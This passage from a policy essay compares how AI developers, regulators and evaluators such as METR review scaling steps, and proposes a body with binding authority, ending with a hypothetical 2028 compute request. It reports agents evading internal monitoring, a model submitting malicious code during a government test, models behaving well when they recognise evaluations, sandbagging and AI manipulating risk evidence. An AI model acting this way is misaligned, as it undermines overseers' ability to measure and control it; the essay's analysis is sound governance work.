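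OpenAI also sought outside advice in December 2025, when it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described the council as an advisory group.

### Google DeepMind: a launch forum

At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Developers must also write a safety case for models that reach certain dangerous capability levels. Under the procedure Google DeepMind (2025) set out in February 2025, "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case before general release. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

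A safety case requires developers to show that the risk is acceptable before the model goes further. Requiring one before large internal rollouts also covers uses that a release gate would miss. But it matters who reads the case. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a section on governance. A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin. Its main complaint was that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to anyone outside.

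### The five questions, company by company

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The company appoints the executives, and trustees choose their successors | The company appoints the advisory group, and the board appoints its committee | The company |
| Do they work on the project? | Executives do, trustees do not | Advisory group does, committee members do not | They work for the company |
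| Who prepares the data? | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
| Does their answer bind? | The executives' does, and the Trust's does in one case | The advisory group's does not, but the committee can halt a release | Yes, for releases |
| Who may change the criteria? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company | The company |

Each AI company prepares its own evidence, as drug sponsors and reactor operators do. In AI, unlike in the other two fields, the product under test may help prepare that evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The company's August Risk Report includes a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but it cannot count as an independent check.

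### What outside evaluators can see

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the closest access at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company gave a METR team "employee-like access," as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it.

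METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any nonpublic information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

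These terms are better than no disclosure but worse than open review, because readers learn what METR concluded and have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Outsiders had to do the same with Entergy's confidential model of the steam dryer at Vermont Yankee, but there the NRC could refuse to clear the next step.

METR cannot stop an AI company from taking the next step. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had disclosed those ties itself.

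The most serious objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot dismiss. More staff and stricter rules on personal ties would make METR's findings more credible, but a company could still proceed despite findings it disliked.

The formal external reviews in Anthropic's policy have the same limit, and they may also come too late. Anthropic sends the Risk Report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the external review first. It delayed pretraining by six weeks, which would have been long enough for a 37-day review.

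Two researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on October 22, 2026, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. Reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though the evaluators who found the gap had no authority to order the change.

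The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to stop a release. Its access can be extensive. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, the institute reported no harm. Evidently, testing a powerful model can itself be a hazardous step.

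The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The agreements did not require the companies to get its approval before releasing a model.

Governments may still find other ways to intervene. The blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions in passing that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 pulled in June 2026. If that is right, it was more like an order to shut down a running reactor than a hold point, because the model had already been released.

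### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on staff being willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement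 on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can legitimately limit what employees share with outsiders, including an evaluator it has invited in. But if staff cannot tell in advance what they may share, the cautious ones will share less, and the evaluator will be unable to tell what it missed. The dose committees that never heard about some adverse events had the same problem.

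California's law forbids AI companies from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports of violations and rules out contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, but it doesn't specify what they may tell an evaluator.

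### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. It must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can therefore learn about a training run before it ends, but the company can continue training without waiting for a reply.

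Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Signatories also commit to using independent evaluators in many cases and to not proceeding if the risks are unacceptable, though the company itself decides whether they are.

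Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles the power of Britain's nuclear regulator to order an operator to stop, but the Act doesn't require AI companies to get consent first, as nuclear operators must. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

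California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

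The law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company change them. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore loosen a criterion, take the next step and publish the justification afterward.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach and gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Even under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed.

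None of these laws requires consent before any of the four decisions. The companies have begun to organize their paperwork around the laws, and OpenAI did so in May 2026 with a separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026). At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves each company free to choose whom it works with and what to do about the findings.

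### Who would judge under the new proposals?

The main bill before the US Congress is the Frontier Act. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the Frontier Act. Their objections suggest that they want the government to vet evaluators and be able to stop a model without first winning in court.

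In Anthropic's draft, the company would judge first and a court would make the final decision. Courts are independent of the company, so the draft does well on the first two questions about independence. But a judge would know little about AI and would have to rely on experts from both sides. The "imminent" standard is also hard to meet before a training run, when the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. The government would carry the burden of proof, whereas the operator carries it at a nuclear hold point.

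The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because of how much state law it would override. Anthropic said the draft's wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's November essay goes further than the October draft. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or tries to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed auditor would provide the outside check, and he wants the government to block development that passes certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. He would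 also let states set stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both positions.

That would put a gate at the start of training, where none of the three companies now has a general one. Licensing matters because it lets someone other than the developer decide which auditors are competent and independent enough to judge. It would help less if the developer still chose and paid the auditor.

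A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place," but the quoted sentence doesn't specify to whom. If each company judged its own demonstration, the limits would work like the hold points that American reactor operators set for themselves.

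OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model predicts two words and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

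The number is attractive because anyone with access to the model can calculate it from the same text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

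The last objection is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep adding dangerous abilities while its score stayed the same.

A better measure could establish that a model had reached a limit, but someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough to go past it. Of the proposals so far, Amodei's most clearly gives that job to someone outside the company.

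## Which features would a body that authorizes AI scaling steps need?

A body that authorizes AI scaling steps would need a nuclear regulator's power to withhold consent and members as separate from the project as a data monitoring committee's. It would also need better access to raw data than either usually gets. None of the four kinds of reviewer in drug trials and reactor startups is a complete model for such a body.

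| Question | Safety review committee (SRC) | Data monitoring committee (DMC) | Plant operations review committee (PORC) | Regulator with hold points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewers? | Sponsor | Usually the sponsor | Operator | Government appoints the leaders, and operators may pay fees |
| Do they work on the project? | Most do | No | Yes | No |
| Who prepares the data they see? | Sponsor or its contractor | A separate statistician, using the trial's data | Plant's test group | Operator, with checks by the regulator's inspectors |
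| Does their answer bind? | Usually | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Who may change the criteria? | Sponsor, with outside approval for substantial changes | Sponsor and committee, by agreement | Plant's managers, after the committee reviews major changes | Regulator, often at the operator's request |

In all four cases, the project under review supplies the original data. A DMC's statistician cannot account for a side effect that a hospital never recorded, and British inspectors found that such gaps had led SRCs to miss stopping criteria. An AI body would face a worse version of this problem, because the developer also owns the computers that run most of the tests.

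### What existing proposals would let a body do

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) details a version for AI, modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Each phase of a large project would need approval from a hypothetical federal agency. For most projects, a board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts would decide whether training could start, and could pause it later.

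*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual path to required approval. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned training runs. Later the regulator could demand a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually some runs might need its approval. Regulators already oversee some products before anyone sells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a new aircraft needs an experimental certificate for testing, and that the builder of a test reactor must file a safety analysis with the NRC.

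Two proposals rely on private reviewers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes licensed organizations that would test AI systems against set requirements and report the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential records. In both designs, someone else would have to use the reviewers' findings to grant or refuse permission. Illinois has already passed a law that requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

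The least intrusive proposal is an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the company's board. Schuett (2023) recommends this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The team could tell directors that a safety procedure was not working. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds practical questions, such as how often to audit and whether to bring in outside staff. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture such a team, so it could help an outside body but not replace one.

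AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It concludes that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than general-purpose models, because it may be impossible to identify all of a general-purpose model's possible harms in advance. *Certified Safe* acknowledges a similar difficulty, citing Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

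This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but authorizing a step requires less. The reviewers have to judge whether the last step went as predicted and whether the safeguards are good enough for the next one. Dose committees make a similar judgment without knowing every harm a drug can cause.

### Steps defined beforehand

Clinical trial protocols define escalation steps in milligrams, and reactor licenses define them in megawatts. AI scaling has no agreed unit, and every candidate unit has a serious flaw.

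Training compute is the easiest measure to use, because a developer knows roughly how much it will need in advance. But as methods improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually corresponds to more capable models. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, reflects some of those improvements but, as Kaplan objected, misses the effects of reinforcement learning.

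Capability scores are closer to what matters, but nobody can measure them until a model is at least partly trained. They are also imprecise. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on an index of overall capability, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

Drug trials address a similar problem by setting both a schedule of doses and a ceiling on exposure. An AI body could likewise use planned compute to determine when a developer has to apply, and capability tests during training to determine when it has to stop.

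Reviews on a fixed schedule are a poor substitute for reviews at each scaling step. The Frontier Act would require an assessment every six months. At the normal pace in Anthropic's example, training becomes 3 times more effective in that time. If the pace doubled, it would become 9 times more effective between assessments. A rule that required a review for each threefold increase would require two reviews in that period.

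Any threshold will cover some harmless models and encourage developers to stay just below it. *Certified Safe* proposes letting the agency examine models that are slightly below the threshold or have unusual designs. This would make the threshold harder to evade, but companies near it would be less sure whether they had to apply.

### No progress without written consent

A developer that must wait for consent has a reason to produce good evidence quickly. The AI Now Institute considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because a drug company cannot earn anything from a drug until the FDA agrees. Once the drug is on the market, the FDA has significantly less power to act. The institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* adds that review before sale puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

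Some researchers want to apply the same principle from nuclear safety to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset levels.

Requiring authorization only before an AI model's release would be too late to prevent theft or misuse inside the company. The developer should therefore need authorization before training the model, and again before staff start using it.

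In the United States, such a rule would probably face a legal challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the Constitution allows the government to require approval for training, releasing a model's weights and giving customers access. AI Now was less sure. It asked how premarket rules would hold up against free speech claims, and what agencies could still do after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress could partly address the concern about agency power by writing the consent requirement explicitly into the statute.

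The harder objection is that rivals elsewhere may not stop. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. A national law would not bind foreign companies, but it would bind every developer in the country, so none of them would lose ground to a domestic competitor by waiting.

How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. If a step normally takes six months and no other work can proceed during a 30-day review, the developer's pace falls by about a seventh. Submitting drafts early could reduce the delay, as it did at Darlington. A country may well accept a delay of a few weeks, but it would find an indefinite refusal much harder to sustain without an agreement with its rivals.

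Some developers might also try to avoid applying. *Certified Safe* predicts that large training runs will be hard to hide because they cost so much. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a developer could spread a run over many small sites, each below the size that a regulator monitors. Heat and electricity use would not reveal these sites, so the regulator would have to watch network traffic and send inspectors.

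### A fixed evidence package

If the developer chooses what to submit, it can leave out whatever looks bad. *Certified Safe* would require five things before training:

- a full description of the model and its training data
- a training schedule, including the amount of compute
- predicted test results at set checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), with a tolerance range for each
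- safeguards strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than predicted
- proof that the data centers are secure

The predictions are the most useful item, because the agency can later compare them with the results. The developer also has a reason to predict accurately, since overestimating capability means paying for safeguards it doesn't need, and underestimating it risks a pause in the middle of training. The French regulator's list for Flamanville 3 suggests a sixth item, a list of known faults with a deadline for repairing each.

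Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their methods before testing begins and label any later additions as exploratory. They also propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a developer could not improve its result by withholding information. An authorizing body should treat that finding as a reason to refuse the scaling step.

The main weakness of any test package is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI found that training a model not to scheme reduced its covert behavior but also made it more aware of its situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the test.

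The effect can be large enough to defeat a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes four out of five tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of the tests. In 100 tests, the chance of seeing no misbehavior rises from 0.6% to 37%:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006, but 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Models that recognize a test do not always behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. It also cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the answers little or not at all.

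*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. It also describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity during a test, and the model then behaved as it did with real users.

The package should therefore include evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as records of how earlier versions behaved in ordinary work inside the company. If too much doubt remains, the body should be free to follow that evaluator's example and decline to rule in the developer's favor.

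A fixed list also goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The body would have to revise its list regularly, preferably between applications, so that nobody can tailor the change to a result.

### Data the developer cannot filter

At the University of California, San Francisco, a monitor reads the original medical records before the dose goes up. An AI body could similarly have direct access to the developer's training logs, checkpoints and test transcripts, and run some of the tests itself. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to the model's internals and records of how the company divides its compute, and let them interview staff.

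Anthropic has offered part of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for embedded evaluators to monitor, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

Reviewers also need control over what they report. Researchers at both Anthropic and METR were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It had several plausible interpretations, and the redactions kept outsiders from assessing it themselves. An authorizing body could keep the same material secret with less harm because it could act on what it read.

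A body with access to several developers' models would be a security risk because it would be an attractive target for spies. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers pass security checks and work in controlled environments that limit copying. If a developer objected to a request for data, an arbitrator would make the final decision. The next scaling step should wait for that decision; otherwise, the developer could gain time by arguing.

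Even deep access would not expose every deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Until they are, the body would have to rely partly on whistleblowers and on heavy penalties for false filings.

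### Appointment and funding outside the developer's control

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. AI developers choose many of their own evaluators today, so the same could happen in AI evaluation.

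Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that all developers would have to pay into. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for organizations in the evaluation business, which stands to gain from compulsory reviews, but their argument against letting developers choose the evaluators they fund doesn't depend on that.

A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta paid for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust with an initial $130 million to cover six years. Meta cannot take that money back, and a board member's contract cannot end without the trustees' consent. But the trust still depends on Meta to add more money.

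Even compulsory fees can give an industry influence over its regulator. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and AI Now objects that the agency must regularly submit its budget to those companies. The law should set an AI body's fees by formula, with no negotiation.

The body also needs independence from any part of government that wants the next scaling step to succeed. *Certified Safe* considers placing its agency in the Energy or Commerce Department, and the Frontier Act would license evaluators through Commerce. Commerce's job includes promoting American business, which creates a conflict like the one in Japan before Fukushima, when the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed its safety regulator. A separate commission with fixed terms would be safer, though the dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 showed that fixed terms do not always prevent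 removal.

### Enough technical knowledge

A body without its own experts will rely on the developer's, as Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the industry's. But most people who understand frontier models work for developers or used to. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the companies' staff. They cite a warning that this could produce an intellectual "monoculture." Two reviewers with no financial ties to a company might still overlook the same danger because they think about risk in the same way.

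Two proposed rules would partly address conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues support barring people from evaluating a company in which they or a close relative hold shares. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Both rules shrink a pool of qualified evaluators that is already too small, so a new body might have to start with short waiting periods and lengthen them as it trains its own people.

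The body should also recruit reviewers from other fields. A specialist in biological weapons or computer security can judge part of a filing without having worked at an AI company. The developer's engineers could explain their results in an open session and then leave before the reviewers decide, as sponsors do at DMC meetings.

### Control over changes to thresholds

The authorizing body should review any developer's proposal to loosen a limit, as NRC staff did at Vermont Yankee. The next scaling step would wait until the body decided. The developer could tighten a limit without approval.

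The body should also decide which changes are minor, because the Watts Bar change was labeled minor and so did not go to the review committee. As at Vermont Yankee, better measurements could justify changing the reading that triggers a stop, but they could not justify accepting more danger.

This control makes the rules less flexible, and Anthropic has complained that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. Aircraft regulators deal with this by adding special conditions to the standard rules. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, according to *Certified Safe*. An AI body could also add special conditions for a model with an unexpected ability, as long as it published them before the developer had to meet them.

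### A deadline for decisions

Without a deadline, a cautious body could block a step by never deciding. But a short deadline can do harm if missing it counts as approval. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

A better rule for AI would give the body about 30 days to decide, counted from when the filing is complete, because developers would otherwise file early and fill in the gaps later. If the body missed the deadline, it would have to explain the delay publicly, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision but could not proceed without authorization.

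The body would need a large staff to meet the deadline. If five AI developers each applied twice a year and every review took the 11,000 hours that NRC staff spent on Vermont Yankee, reviews would take 110,000 hours a year, or about 61 people working 1,800 hours each. If the pace of AI development doubled, the body would need about 122. A national agency could employ that many people, but the body could easily become a bottleneck if it had to compete with AI companies for staff while paying government salaries.

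The workload could also grow as training methods improve and more companies cross the threshold. *Certified Safe* notes this problem and the risk that only large companies could afford to comply. Raising the threshold from time to time would help with both, but only if models below the new threshold were no longer dangerous.

### Published reasons

An AI body should publish the criteria, results and reasoning for each decision, along with any disagreement among its members, so that outsiders can check its work. Outsiders could catch the arithmetic error in the NRC's memo on Vermont Yankee, but they can't check Canada's decisions this way from its one-page consent letters.

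The body could not publish everything, because some test results would help criminals or reveal a developer's methods. Kalkar and colleagues suggest several versions of each report. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full version, and the public would receive a statement in a standard format with the scope, result and limits of the review. The body, not the developer, should decide what to remove, and it should describe in general terms what it removed.

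Publishing reasons takes time and may attract lawsuits from developers that disagree. But it builds a record of decisions, so later applicants can see what the body expects.

### Protected contact with staff

AI researchers may know about a failed test or a rushed decision that is missing from the filing, just as the operators at Watts Bar had doubts that did not appear in the written procedure.

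The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why the rules must be clear in advance. The law should name the authorizing body as a protected recipient, so that employees can approach it and answer its questions without permission. A developer should not be able to punish them for this or require a manager to attend these conversations. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers, and Schuett suggests that an internal audit team could serve as their contact point. Some employees will trust an outsider more than an internal team, especially if senior managers are the problem.

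Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the body would need to check each claim against records before acting on it. It would also need to penalize its own staff for disclosing trade secrets, because confidential information may leak.

### Power to halt between steps

An AI model can develop an unexpected ability between reviews, just as Vermont Yankee reached a limit between plateaus. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer test the model at frequent checkpoints and revise its predictions if a result falls outside the tolerance range. The board could halt training in extreme cases, for example if a model had already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training. It could also halt a run that it probably would not have authorized had it known the revised predictions.

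Stopping a training run is easier than stopping most other hazardous work, because the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. But if a run used 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, pausing it for a day would still waste $4.8 million unless the company used the chips for something else. A body that halts runs too readily could do serious damage, so an emergency order should expire after a few days unless the full board renews it.

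The body's power should extend to models the company already uses internally. Brundage and colleagues would have an audit finding lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The body's consent could lapse in a similar way, as it could under the French rules for Flamanville 3.

### A hypothetical request to triple training compute

In this hypothetical example, a developer called Alder trained its current model with 2 × 10²⁷ computing operations and wants to use 6 × 10²⁷ for the next one. By law, it needs consent from an agency called the Authority.

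The most important test is a set of 200 hacking tasks. Alder's safeguards are adequate for a model that can solve up to half of such tasks, so the hard limit is 50%. Above that, Alder must stop training and lock the checkpoint away. At a warning limit of 40%, Alder must pause until the Authority agrees that it can continue.

The gap between the limits is an allowance for error. With only 200 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 50% could easily score about 7 points too low by chance:

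1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.069

The Authority adds 3 points for other errors, which gives 50 − 7 − 3 = 40.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 17 | Alder files a draft, and the Authority's staff begin checking it |
| March 1 | Alder files the final version, which predicts scores of 24% at 2 × 10²⁷ operations, 31% at 4 × 10²⁷ and 35% at 6 × 10²⁷ |
| March 24 | The Authority consents in writing and publishes its reasons |
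| March 27 | Training starts |
| April 17 | At 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the model scores 24%, as predicted |
| May 8 | At 4 × 10²⁷, it scores 41%, and Alder pauses training |
| May 15 | Alder asks the Authority to raise the warning limit to 47% |
| June 2 | The Authority raises it to 43.5% and allows training up to 5 × 10²⁷ |

In its request, Alder argues that some of the tasks leaked into the training data and inflated the score, and that a larger test would need a smaller allowance for error. Alder expects the model to reach about 46% by the end of the run, so a limit of 47% would let it finish.

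The Authority's staff test both checkpoints on 800 reserve tasks that Alder has never seen. The earlier checkpoint solves 24% and the later one 38%. Staff also briefly train a copy of the later checkpoint on similar tasks to check whether it was performing below its ability, but the score barely changes.

Alder is right about the allowance. Using four times as many tasks halves the chance error, to about 3.5 points, so the warning limit can rise to 50 − 3.5 − 3 = 43.5%, while the hard limit stays the same.

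That is not enough for the whole run. The score rose 14 points when compute doubled from 2 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷. If each further doubling adds the same amount, the predictions are:

- at 5 × 10²⁷ operations: 38 + 14 × log₂(5/4) = 42.5%
- at 6 × 10²⁷ operations: 38 + 14 × log₂(6/4) = 46.2%

Only the first is below the new warning limit, so the Authority lets Alder go to 2.5 times the compute of its current model instead of 3 times. Because two checkpoints are weak evidence for a prediction, the Authority also requires another test at 4.5 × 10²⁷. Alder resumes training on June 2, after a 25-day pause. To use the rest of the compute it asked for, Alder must strengthen its safeguards enough to justify a higher hard limit, then file again.
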